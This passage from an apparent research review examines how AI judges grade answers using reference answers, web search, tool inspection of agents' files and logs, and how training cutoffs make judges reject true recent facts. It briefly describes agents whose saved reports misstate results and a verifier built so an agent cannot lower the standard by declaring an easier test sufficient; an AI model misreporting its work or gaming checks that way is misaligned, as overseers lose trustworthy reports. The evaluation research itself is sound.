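| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 2.3 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for every plausible swap, but it widened the gap for random swaps on three of the four datasets. PopQA was the exception, perhaps because most of its questions are "who" questions, where another person's name still makes sense as an answer. The gap of 66.2 points on SciQ implies an accuracy of at most 33.8% with swapped references. GPT-4o accepted true answers that contradicted the reference more often than it accepted false answers that matched it, so it was no longer just rejecting everything on that dataset.

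Reasoning lets a judge compare the answer with the reference carefully, but it also lets the judge notice that the reference is absurd. In one case the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the answer agreed. GPT-4o wrote that both were wrong and the enemy should be Shere Khan, then failed the answer. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o overrode the reference with its own knowledge. Because they picked only cases that had gone wrong, the sample shows how the failure happens but not how often.

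Prompting an evaluator to reason can also make its grading worse when it has an ordinary reference. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language education, compared three grading prompts on 48 tasks that humans had also scored. The prompt with a reference and step-by-step reasoning did worse than both a prompt with only a reference and a plain prompt.

Nobody has directly tested why the models trained to think did so much better. Their training may have made them more likely to keep to the task as stated, which here was to compare two pieces of text. A thinking model's reasoning might include that the reference looks wrong, and the model might still return the verdict that the instructions require. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 are also separately trained models, not one model with thinking switched on or off, so other differences in training could explain part of the improvement.

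Thinking may not help every judge much. On SciQ with random swaps, the thinking version of the smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, scored 58.3%, and the ordinary version scored 54.7%. The ordinary version failed most answers of both kinds and the thinking version passed most answers of both kinds, so thinking changed which mistakes the judge made but hardly changed how many. Still, GPT-5, released in 2025, was already close to the ideal, so a strong current judge will probably disregard references much less often than GPT-4o did.

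### When the reference is wrong

In the swapped-reference experiment, a judge that fails the Bing Russell answer is counted as making an error, but many developers would welcome a judge that notices when a reference is wrong. Real references also contain mistakes. Some were wrong from the start, like the 15 faulty GPT-4 references that Krumdick and colleagues found, and others have gone out of date.

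A subtly wrong reference does more damage than none. In the finance study, references that the team edited to be wrong cut kappa from 0.46 to 0.21, while references from unrelated questions left it about the same. A judge can dismiss a mortgage answer to a lease question more easily than a lease calculation with one false step, so it fails correct responses that disagree with the flawed calculation. Judges still passed some correct responses, mostly after wrongly claiming that the response agreed with the reference. In some cases, a judge identified the reference's error and overruled it.

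Even leading experts write faulty reference answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. They graded answers by comparing numbers, because an AI judge would have added another source of error. Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers appeared wrong at first, but the team went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in their solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

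The team found these errors because a strong model disagreed with the reference. If a model had made the same mistake as the specialist, the two answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked the reference. Some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

Wrong references matter more as the graded models improve. Suppose that a share $w$ of the references is wrong, that a model is right with probability $p$ regardless of which references are wrong, and that its mistakes never match a wrong reference. A judge that strictly follows the references passes a share $p(1-w)$ of the answers. Among the answers it fails, the share that is actually right is

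$$\frac{pw}{1-p(1-w)}$$

If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong and a model is right half the time, 9% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually right. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the figure is 83%, so most of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the answer key.

A developer therefore has to decide whether the judge may overrule the reference. One compromise would be to ask the judge whether the answer matches the reference and, separately, whether the reference is wrong. Grading by the first question keeps the marks consistent, and a human can check the references that the judge flags as wrong. This would have flagged the Bing Russell reference while still marking the answer correct. But a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can't tell that a reference is wrong, so errors would go unnoticed in the cases where the judge depends on the reference.

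### What references cost, and where there are none

Each finance question took about an hour to write, answer and check, or roughly 160 hours for the whole set. A typical physics problem would take a world expert up to a day without AI, whereas Astra answered them for under $3 each on average. This much work is acceptable for a benchmark, because the same reference answer can be used to grade every model, but it is much harder to justify for a question that one user asks once.

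References also work best where there is a single right answer, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference does harm when it is one acceptable answer among many. On question-answering pairs, they found that a judge which already had the supporting facts gained 0.051 in balanced accuracy when it also received the reference. On summaries, a reference led the judge to wrongly object to more sentences, presumably because a good summary can include points that the reference leaves out. The summary result is shaky because it was statistically significant under only one of their two scoring methods.

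Law essays fall between these cases, since two sound solutions can make the same argument in very different words. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law examinations, gives three judges from different developers the case, a reference solution and the essay, and takes the median score. It also has the judges grade the reference solution itself, the solution to another case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If the last two score well, the judges are rewarding legal style instead of comparing the essay with the reference. Any developer who grades with references could run the same test with little extra work.

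Even short answers need a rule for what counts as a match. *Judging the Judges* (2024) tells human graders to reject "December" when the reference is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra detail is right. For longer answers, no rule settles every case. In the finance study's expert labels, hosted on Hugging Face, two annotators marked GPT-4o's explanation of a two-stage valuation model as correct and a third was not sure, although all three had the reference.

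No reference exists for new research questions and most everyday requests. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend testing the judge on a sample with references before trusting it without them. That only works if the sample resembles the other questions, and questions that someone has already answered may well be easier. AICET used human labels for some of the models to estimate the judges' bias and correct for it, which gave more accurate results than combining the verdicts of several judges. Such a correction can give a fair estimate of how often a model is right, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so it can't prevent training from rewarding them.

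## When does searching for evidence correct a judge?

Most user questions come without a reference answer, but a judge with a search tool can look for the missing facts. Search should help where extra thinking can't, because it brings in information from outside the model. The measured effects range from very large gains to losses, and some of the largest gains have little to do with missing facts.

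### Checking one claim at a time

Most searching judges follow a procedure that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It is meant for long answers, in which one false date can hide among many correct facts. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge on it. One of their test answers describes the Leaning Tower of Pisa and gives the final design nine stories. The judge would handle this claim as follows:

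1. It splits the answer into claims that each state a single fact.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "The final design included nine stories" becomes "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine stories".
3. It writes search queries for the claim, by default no more than three.
4. It compares the results with the claim. If they give the tower eight stories, it marks the claim as unsupported.
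5. It combines the findings on all the claims into a score for the answer, or into a choice between two answers.

SAFE also drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites the criticism that this step discards many claims a search could have checked. Findeis and colleagues left the step out.

Splitting answers into claims seems to work well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated its source answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

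Combining the findings is harder. Those answers contained 27 claims each on average. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of true claims, independently of each other, and failed any answer with a rejected claim, as the strict rule in the finance study would require, it would fail 56% of error-free answers with 27 claims. An answer may also depend on more than its separate facts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adapted SAFE to medical and legal cases. It kept only the claims that a Google search could settle, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet weigh the findings and judge the answer as a whole.

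### A fuller prompt almost matched search

Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 questions. They put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one of the answers, and the judge had to choose the unaltered one. When the prompt only asked for the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. The search procedure raised this to 81%.

A prompt from the benchmark Arena-Hard gives the judge more detailed instructions and tells it to write its own answer for comparison. GPT-4o reached 78% with this prompt and no search, and the search system raised that only to 80%.

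The fuller prompt produced 15 of the 18 points without supplying any facts, so most of the errors that search seemed to correct were probably not knowledge-bound. GPT-4o probably had the facts in its weights, but the simple prompt didn't lead it to recall or use them. This is plausible because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, had written the original answers from its own knowledge. The study can't show whether the instructions or the judge's own answer made the difference. It also reports only totals, so search and the fuller prompt may have corrected partly different pairs.

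The step from 78% to 80% doesn't show what search adds to a good prompt either, because the system uses a different final prompt when it checks facts. It uses the Arena-Hard prompt only when no tool seems useful, which happened in about 2% of cases on this dataset, so the 80% and 81% come from almost the same system with different fallbacks. In a separate test, the team kept the Arena-Hard prompt and gave GPT-4o direct access to search and a code interpreter. Accuracy did not notably improve on any of four datasets, and GPT-4o often failed to follow the required output format.

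The tools helped more with difficult programming problems, where the judge had to choose between a correct solution and a faulty one by GPT-4. With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o chose correctly only 38% of the time, perhaps because it preferred the style of a related model. Running the code raised this to 72%. But a judge could in principle trace the program by hand, so the tool mostly replaced reasoning the judge had failed to do. A correction by a tool, like one by a reference answer, therefore doesn't prove that the judge lacked knowledge.

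Tools can also make a judge worse. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4o was already right more than 97% of the time, accuracy fell by up to 9 points. On some safety items, the judge fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal.

### When the search finds the verdict

Political fact-checking shows a much larger gain from search. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured performance with the F1 score,

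$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where precision $P$ is the share of a model's uses of a label that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the claims deserving that label that the model finds. They averaged the score over the six labels.

Models without search or special reasoning training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. When reasoning models improved, they gained 0.06 on average. GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with search than without it, but the two Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

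This is weaker support for the simple account than it appears. In 46% of its ratings, GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim it was rating, so it had found the label as well as the evidence. The scale is also a problem, because no fact about the world settles whether PolitiFact would call a claim "Half True" or "Mostly True".

The models scored highest, up to 0.90, when they received summaries of PolitiFact articles. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model only had to find the matching summary and copy the label, as it could with a supplied reference answer. A fairer test of search would block pages that contain the verdict but leave the evidence available.

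### Facts about the world and the state of a file

Some facts can't be in any model's weights or on any web page. If an AI agent reports that it has corrected a spreadsheet, the only way to check is to look at the spreadsheet. You et al. distinguish such unrecorded states from facts about the world that the judge merely lacks. A larger judge with a later training cutoff may have more of those facts, but it would still have to look at the spreadsheet.

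Their survey uses the name Agent-as-a-Judge for a judge that carries out checks and uses the results before it decides. In simplified form, the context $C$ from the earlier formula grows with each check:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{o_t\}, \qquad \hat{y} = J(x, C_T)$$

At each step, the judge takes an action, such as running a search or opening a file, and adds the result $o_t$ to what it already has. After $T$ steps, it gives its verdict.

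You et al. found no general advantage for tool-using judges on the usual benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the best one scored 66.7%, while a judge of similar size without tools scored 67.7%. But these benchmarks consist of fixed pairs of responses, and the best tool-using judge could only run code, not look up facts.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks, which involve web research, files and databases, or office programs. The researchers restored the files and programs to the state in which the agent had left them, so that the judge could inspect them. With tools, the average F1 score (out of 100) rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini at low reasoning effort, and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both starting scores were low, since a rule that passed every piece of work would score 67 if half the agents had succeeded.

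The table gives error rates, in percent, without and with tools for three types of task. One research task, for example, is to find three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States.

| Judge and task | Good work that the judge failed | Bad work that the judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, PowerPoint | 66.7 → 28.6 | 14.3 → 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, PowerPoint | 54.0 → 20.6 | 11.1 → 11.1 |
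| GPT-5 mini, Excel | 35.1 → 24.6 | 36.8 → 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Excel | 28.1 → 21.1 | 33.3 → 19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini, web research | 37.5 → 27.6 | 39.3 → 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, web research | 49.3 → 17.4 | 20.6 → 36.1 |

Judges that lack a fact about the world tend to pass too many answers, but GPT-5 mini failed two-thirds of the good presentations when it couldn't open them. Access to the Excel files reduced both kinds of error, although each office program has only about 40 records. On web research, search made both judges better at accepting correct findings, but it hardly helped GPT-5 mini reject false ones, and DeepSeek accepted many more false findings with search than without it. A single supportive page can be enough to accept a claim, but the judge may have to find a page that contradicts the claim to reject it.

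### Access to the evidence is not enough

Two other systems from 2026 add rules about what counts as evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, which grades a personal assistant's work against a list of criteria. One part of the system examines the final state of the files and the log of the agent's actions, then proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate checker opens each source and rejects any claim it doesn't support. Another model call then accepts a verdict only if the surviving claims justify it. In one case, the agent's saved report put a user's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved came to $1,832.48. The judge could find this error only by comparing the report with the log.

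The team ran five systems on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared their judgments with human ones on 2,586 criteria. The F1 score here measures how well each system finds the criteria that the agent did not meet.

| System | What it can inspect besides the agent's response | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and action log | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Changes between snapshots of the state | 0.92 |
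| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge (the original 2024 system) | Final state and action log | 0.52 |

All the systems used the same model, so differences in parametric knowledge can't explain the gap between Autorubric and the top three. In a smaller test, Sauron's score fell by 0.15 when it no longer had the log. But the original Agent-as-a-Judge, which was designed for grading code, had access to everything Sauron had and still did worse than the system that saw only the response.

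A test with planted faults supports the same conclusion. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean copies. Autorubric, given the full log, caught 84% with 13% false alarms.

Sanayei and colleagues also read all 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with the human graders. In 62 of them, the disagreement was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Most often, Sauron read the criterion too literally and failed the agent over a single clause. Once Sauron could see the evidence and had to cite it, nearly all its remaining errors came from applying a different standard than the human graders did, which more searching wouldn't correct.

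*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing the best of five attempts at a programming task. One model call lists the claims in an attempt. Another works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so that the agent can't lower the standard by declaring an easier test sufficient. Further calls propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, and a check that fails to run never counts as a pass.

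On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, the system picked a successful attempt 30 times. A judge that ran on the same model but only read the record of each attempt did so 24 times. This judge had little evidence to work with, since 77% of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 36 tasks, some of the difference could be due to chance.

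The system's six misses had three causes, and knowing more about programming would not have prevented any of them. In two, its checks relied on files that the agent itself had produced. In two others, it read one clause of the task too literally and rejected the only good attempt. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, which in one case needed an image model missing from its test environment.

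### How a search goes wrong

Searching can't help when no page contains the needed fact, as with a company's internal accounts, and it may do harm. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested question-answering agents on a searchable collection after removing every document that supported the right answer, which left only irrelevant and misleading ones. Without search, six models found the right answer at least once in four attempts for 26.1% of the questions on average. When they searched the stripped collection, the figure was 6.2%. The misleading documents apparently drew the models away from answers they could have recalled. A judge may be just as vulnerable, so it should probably record its initial answer before searching and treat a search that finds nothing as no evidence either way.

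Pages that do address the claim can be wrong, out of date or copied from each other. One answer in AJ-Bench cites a Reddit post and a YouTube video of a press tour as evidence for a film's Chinese release date. The fact-checker by Findeis and colleagues leaves the model to judge whether a page is reliable, with no separate test. Counting the pages that agree isn't a safe substitute. If three independent pages are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but if two copied the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The answering model may also have learned a false claim from the same page that the judge finds, in which case the search will seem to confirm the mistake.

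The judge may also read too little. Search engines return short extracts, and *ElementCheck* (2026) notes that a successor to SAFE collects longer passages because the extracts often aren't sufficient. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied claims in AI-written research reports, which may depend on details deep inside several papers. Its judge reads the whole report for context, searches broadly, asks follow-up questions about each document, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. Its accuracy was 27.5 points higher than SAFE's. This may somewhat overstate its advantage, because AI judges helped to revise the benchmark's labels whenever a reviewer found their evidence stronger. The original labels were a poor standard, though, since specialists working alone had judged only 60.8% of a set of test claims correctly, even in their own fields.

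Finally, the judge may search only to confirm what it already believes. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half the queries came from a model's own guesses rather than from anything it had read, and the share grew as the search went on. When a model found a document that supported the right answer, it used that evidence less than a third of the time. The answer a judge is grading can add to this bias by supplying a guess. A search for "Leaning Tower of Pisa nine stories" favours pages that repeat the claim, while "How many stories does the Leaning Tower of Pisa have?" doesn't suggest an answer. Nobody seems to have measured how much the wording of a query affects judges.

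### What thinking adds to a search

The two lease examples show why a judge needs both search and thinking. A search for the short-term limit in IFRS 16 would correct the verdict on the crane, since the standard is public. For the laptops, a search would confirm the lease rule and find nothing wrong with the method, but it wouldn't reveal that the answer miscounted April to December as eight months. The judge has to count the months itself. Splitting an answer into claims can hide such errors, because every claim may be true even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

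The BrowseComp-Plus comparison also suggests that the two work best together, since more thinking helped GPT-5-mini only when it could search.

Shi and colleagues classified the errors that judges still made when they had tools. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the web research tasks, about 6% of these errors came from a missing or unsuitable tool call. In about 40%, the judge misread what the tool returned, and in about 54%, it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one file task, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each outside. The judge found the copies and stated the correct rule, but passed the work because it considered the agent's reading of the task "defensible".

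These labels are rough. One case listed as a misread result is attributed to the judge lacking the expertise to find a bug in a program. Still, most of the errors came after the judge had looked in a suitable place, so search often turns a judge's knowledge problem into a reasoning problem.

More thinking did not reliably solve that problem. With tools available, GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 77 with thinking on or off. By contrast, allowing DeepSeek more rounds of tool use raised its scores on all the tasks tested, especially when the limit had been very low.

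Sometimes only analysis can show that an answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues also let their system check an agent's work in progress, which took about ten times as long. On one problem from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by about $e^{-34.6}$, or less than a millionth of a billionth. No numerical check could tell the two apart, but the system refuted the answer analytically, and the agent then corrected it.

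## Why do AI judges mark recent facts as wrong?

A judge can be wrong about a fact it learned correctly, because the fact has changed since its training. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) collected recent changes like this in *BlindToChange*. For example, Anne Hidalgo left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. A judge whose training data end in 2025 has probably stored Hidalgo as the current mayor, with high confidence. If a newer model names her successor, the judge marks the answer wrong because it conflicts with the stored name and nothing in the judge's weights indicates that the name is out of date.

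This is a knowledge-bound error, because one sentence naming the new mayor would correct it. The judge fails a true answer here, unlike in the crane example, where the judge passed a false one.

### Changed facts and unheard-of events

Sometimes the judge has no older fact to compare with a recent claim. In December 2024, for example, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel. A judge with an earlier training cutoff can assess a report of the killing only by whether it is plausible and whether the training data would have covered a real event like this.

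The second question is reasonable for older events. Suppose that half the reports a judge sees are invented, and that it recalls 90% of real events from before its cutoff. If it doesn't recall a report from that period, the probability that the report is invented is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

The judge can't recall real events from after its cutoff any more than invented ones, so the probability that an event it doesn't recall is invented is only 50%. If it still treats every such event as invented, it will reject true and false reports alike.

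The 2025 paper *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* found that GPT-4o and another model easily caught false stories about well-known people, such as one in which Kobe Bryant rejoined the Lakers. The models were much less certain about unlikely recent events.

A judge may also keep rejecting a true claim after it sees the evidence. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on true claims about events after their cutoffs, keeping only claims that the models had rejected. GPT-4o mini had rejected 86% of them in every repeated run. After reading a correct source, it still rejected 44%, compared with 75% for Phi-4 and 3% for Llama 3 8B.

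It isn't clear whether models accept new events more readily than corrections to old beliefs. Where Llama 3 8B had been consistently wrong, evidence changed its verdict on 95% of the new events and 31% of the older claims. For Phi-4, the figures were 24% and 43%. Llama's 95% may also reflect a tendency to accept whatever evidence it is given. All the new claims were true, so a model that accepted every claim would get a perfect score, and false evidence reversed 70% of Llama's consistently correct verdicts on older claims.

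### A cutoff is not a single date

Developers usually give one cutoff date per model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested how well these dates match what models know. They wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. An AI judge with reference answers scored each response from 0 to 2. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a model's average score dropped abruptly.

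| Model | Declared cutoff | Measured drops | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data ended in early 2023 and that later training added only selected material. But the model also declined more questions in the middle period (47%, up from 29%). If declined questions scored zero, it averaged about 1.75 on the questions it attempted in each of the first two periods, so the extra refusals account for the whole first drop. It may have declined because it lacked the information,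 or because training had made it more likely to decline questions about recent events. A judge that has to return a verdict can't decline, so its errors could begin well before the declared cutoff.

Asking the judge for its cutoff doesn't help much. Grok-4's answer was a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b's was September 2021, two years before its measured drop. Models don't often mention their cutoff unprompted either. In *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese misinformation, they acknowledged it less than 30% of the time on average.

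### When the old answer comes to mind first

When a fact changes before a model's training cutoff, the training data can contain both the old and the new version. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on such changes, using announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and reports of disease outbreaks. They set the correct answers according to each model's cutoff, so the model had a fair chance of having seen them.

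Between 23% and 54% of the free-text answers were outdated, depending on the model and subject. But in 32% to 45% of those cases, depending on the subject, the models picked the current answer when it was one of several options. Some of those picks must be lucky guesses, since guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. In the rest, the models probably knew the current answer but failed to recall it when answering in free text.

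In another of the study's tests, which resembles judging, models had to confirm a current fact (for example, that an Amazon service keeps certain data for 90 days) and reject a false alternative (that it keeps the data for 14). GPT-5 mini got both questions right for 43% of the changing facts about Amazon's services, compared with 66% of the stable ones. Seeing the right answer therefore helps a judge, but older versions of the fact still interfere.

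### How often do judges reject true recent claims?

The most direct measurements come from tests of AI models that check citations. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked 12 models without search whether bibliography entries were real. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine papers in a set mostly from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025.

Seven other models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the recent papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the latest training cutoffs, flagged 12.0% and 7.3%, almost the same as for older papers. They may have seen the recent papers in training, or they may be less likely to treat an unfamiliar title as fake. A test of whether Opus could name a paper's authors from its title supported the second explanation, but Kim and colleagues consider this evidence preliminary.

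These errors can affect real decisions. The machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. The conference reported a significant rate of false alarms, but it is unclear how many involved recent papers.

Studies of general fact-checking disagree on whether models are less accurate on recent claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.1% on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% on later ones. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), it rose from 72.6% on claims from before the model's cutoff to 80.5% on later ones.

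Part of the explanation is that a new claim can concern an old fact. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) gives the example of a recently checked claim about a 1986 American law, which a model could judge from its training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) similarly criticises a benchmark of legal questions because its later questions don't necessarily depend on how the law changed.

Overall accuracy can also hide the error, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims they suspect are false. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar can therefore score well while rejecting every true recent claim. Studies need to report the error rate on true claims separately, as Kim and colleagues do.

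Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had GPT-4o mini answer as simulated American adults and rate how believable it found true and AI-written false claims about events after its cutoff. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rated false claims on which it reported no factual basis only 0.28 points lower, on average, than true claims. A briefing on common persuasion tactics, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, widened the gap to 1.66 points. The briefing contained no facts about the events, so the model must have used the wording. Wording may not help a judge much when a wrong answer is written as plainly as a right one.

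The evidence is narrow, though not mostly anecdotal. It covers citations and news claims, and hardly any of it comes from judges grading other models' answers.

### When the reference is out of date

The same change in the world can also cause the opposite error, in which the judge fails a current answer because the reference answer is old. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of this problem. For each of $n$ questions whose answers change over time, let $y_i$ be the benchmark's reference answer, $y_i^*$ the answer that is right today and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

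The Dataset Drift Score is the share of references that are out of date:

$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[y_i \ne y_i^*]$$

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share of questions on which the model is right today but the reference marks it wrong:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \text{ and } \hat{y}_i \ne y_i]$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's accuracy against today's facts minus its accuracy against the references:

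$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

One benchmark from 2023 asks for the world's most populated country and gives China as the answer. The right answer is now India. The question contributes to the three sums as follows:

| Model's answer | Drift | Misleading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| China | 1 | 0 | −1 |
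| United States | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a test has three more questions, all with current references, and a model answers all four correctly by today's facts. All three measures are then 25%, and a judge that follows the references gives the model 75% instead of 100%. An old judge might do no better without the reference, since it may also have stored China as the answer. When the reference and the judge's stored knowledge are out of date in the same way, they don't conflict, so the judge will probably follow the reference. Judges in *Judging Against the Reference* reliably did this when a reference agreed with their stored knowledge.

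Across five popular benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues found that 24% to 64% of the references for time-sensitive questions were outdated by July 2025. Some of these figures are hard to believe. The 64% is for BoolQ, whose questions are yes-or-no, so even random answers would disagree with the references only half the time. On another benchmark, 24.19% of the references were outdated and GPT-4o mini's misleading rate was 24.06%, which would mean that this small model knew the new answer to nearly every outdated question. Human checkers found the search for current answers to be about 90% accurate, and its errors may have inflated both measures.

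Even a judge that can see the newer evidence may defer to an old record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards. Each answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and the judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of which standards had been replaced, but the researchers had deleted the relevant entry from that record. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

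| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, labelled an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

These judges had enough information to flag a possible replacement, so the errors aren't simply knowledge-bound. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that were still valid, as many as with no record at all. It seems to have gone back to judging without the record instead of comparing it with the texts.

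### Dates, fresh references and "cannot verify"

The simplest remedy is to state today's date in the prompt. Nakshatri and colleagues found that the date alone generally didn't help the models they tested recall current facts, but naming the exact service and feature raised accuracy by up to 11 points. For a judge, the date is more useful as a reason to doubt its own knowledge. When Kim and colleagues reminded models of their training cutoffs, the models wrongly flagged fewer recent papers, but mostly because they more often answered that they were uncertain.

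A current reference answer helps more because it supplies the missing fact. The judge in *LLMLagBench* was a version of DeepSeek-V3 whose knowledge of the news fell sharply in mid-2024. It still graded answers about later events, and on a sample its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappas of 0.81 and 0.83). References should also include the date they were last checked. Judges appear able to use such dates, although nobody seems to have tested dated references directly. When Shah and colleagues changed the question to ask about a time before the replacement, the four judges almost never called the older standard outdated.

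A judge that is allowed to answer "cannot verify" can avoid rejecting a true claim it doesn't know about, but a person or a search still has to check the claim. This also works only if the judge uses the option when it should. gpt-oss-120b declined only about a third of the questions about facts from after its measured cutoff, although the prompt told it to say when it didn't know.

### Outdated pages

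A judge can search for recent facts, but old pages stay online. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured in *HOH* how much outdated pages harm models that answer questions from retrieved pages. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia and turned the changes into 96,124 questions. For example, a basketball player's article listed his team as the Los Angeles Clippers in July 2024 and the Denver Nuggets in August. They gave each model the current date and the date of each page, and told it to prefer the latest information.

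| Pages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current page and an irrelevant one | 93.2% | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| Current page and an outdated one | 83.0% | 68.1% | 55.6% |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers. An outdated page lowered accuracy much more than an irrelevant one, even though the current page was always there. When a search returned only outdated pages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. They were more likely to express uncertainty when the search returned nothing useful.

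Sorting the pages by date has no reliable effect. When given just the current and the outdated page, the larger Llama model did better with the newest first (90.1% versus 75.1%), while Qwen did much better with the oldest first (70.0% versus 42.1%). These are fairly small models from 2024, so current judges may handle dated pages better.

When the search was made to favour recent pages, the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. A strict date limit could be worse, because a page from 2019 may still be the best source for a fact that hasn't changed.

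For very recent facts, the databases may be out of date too. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 look up citations in three databases, and it tended to flag a paper if even one of them had no match. They recommend flagging a paper only when several sources lack it, and otherwise leaving the case to a person.

### Noticing that time has passed

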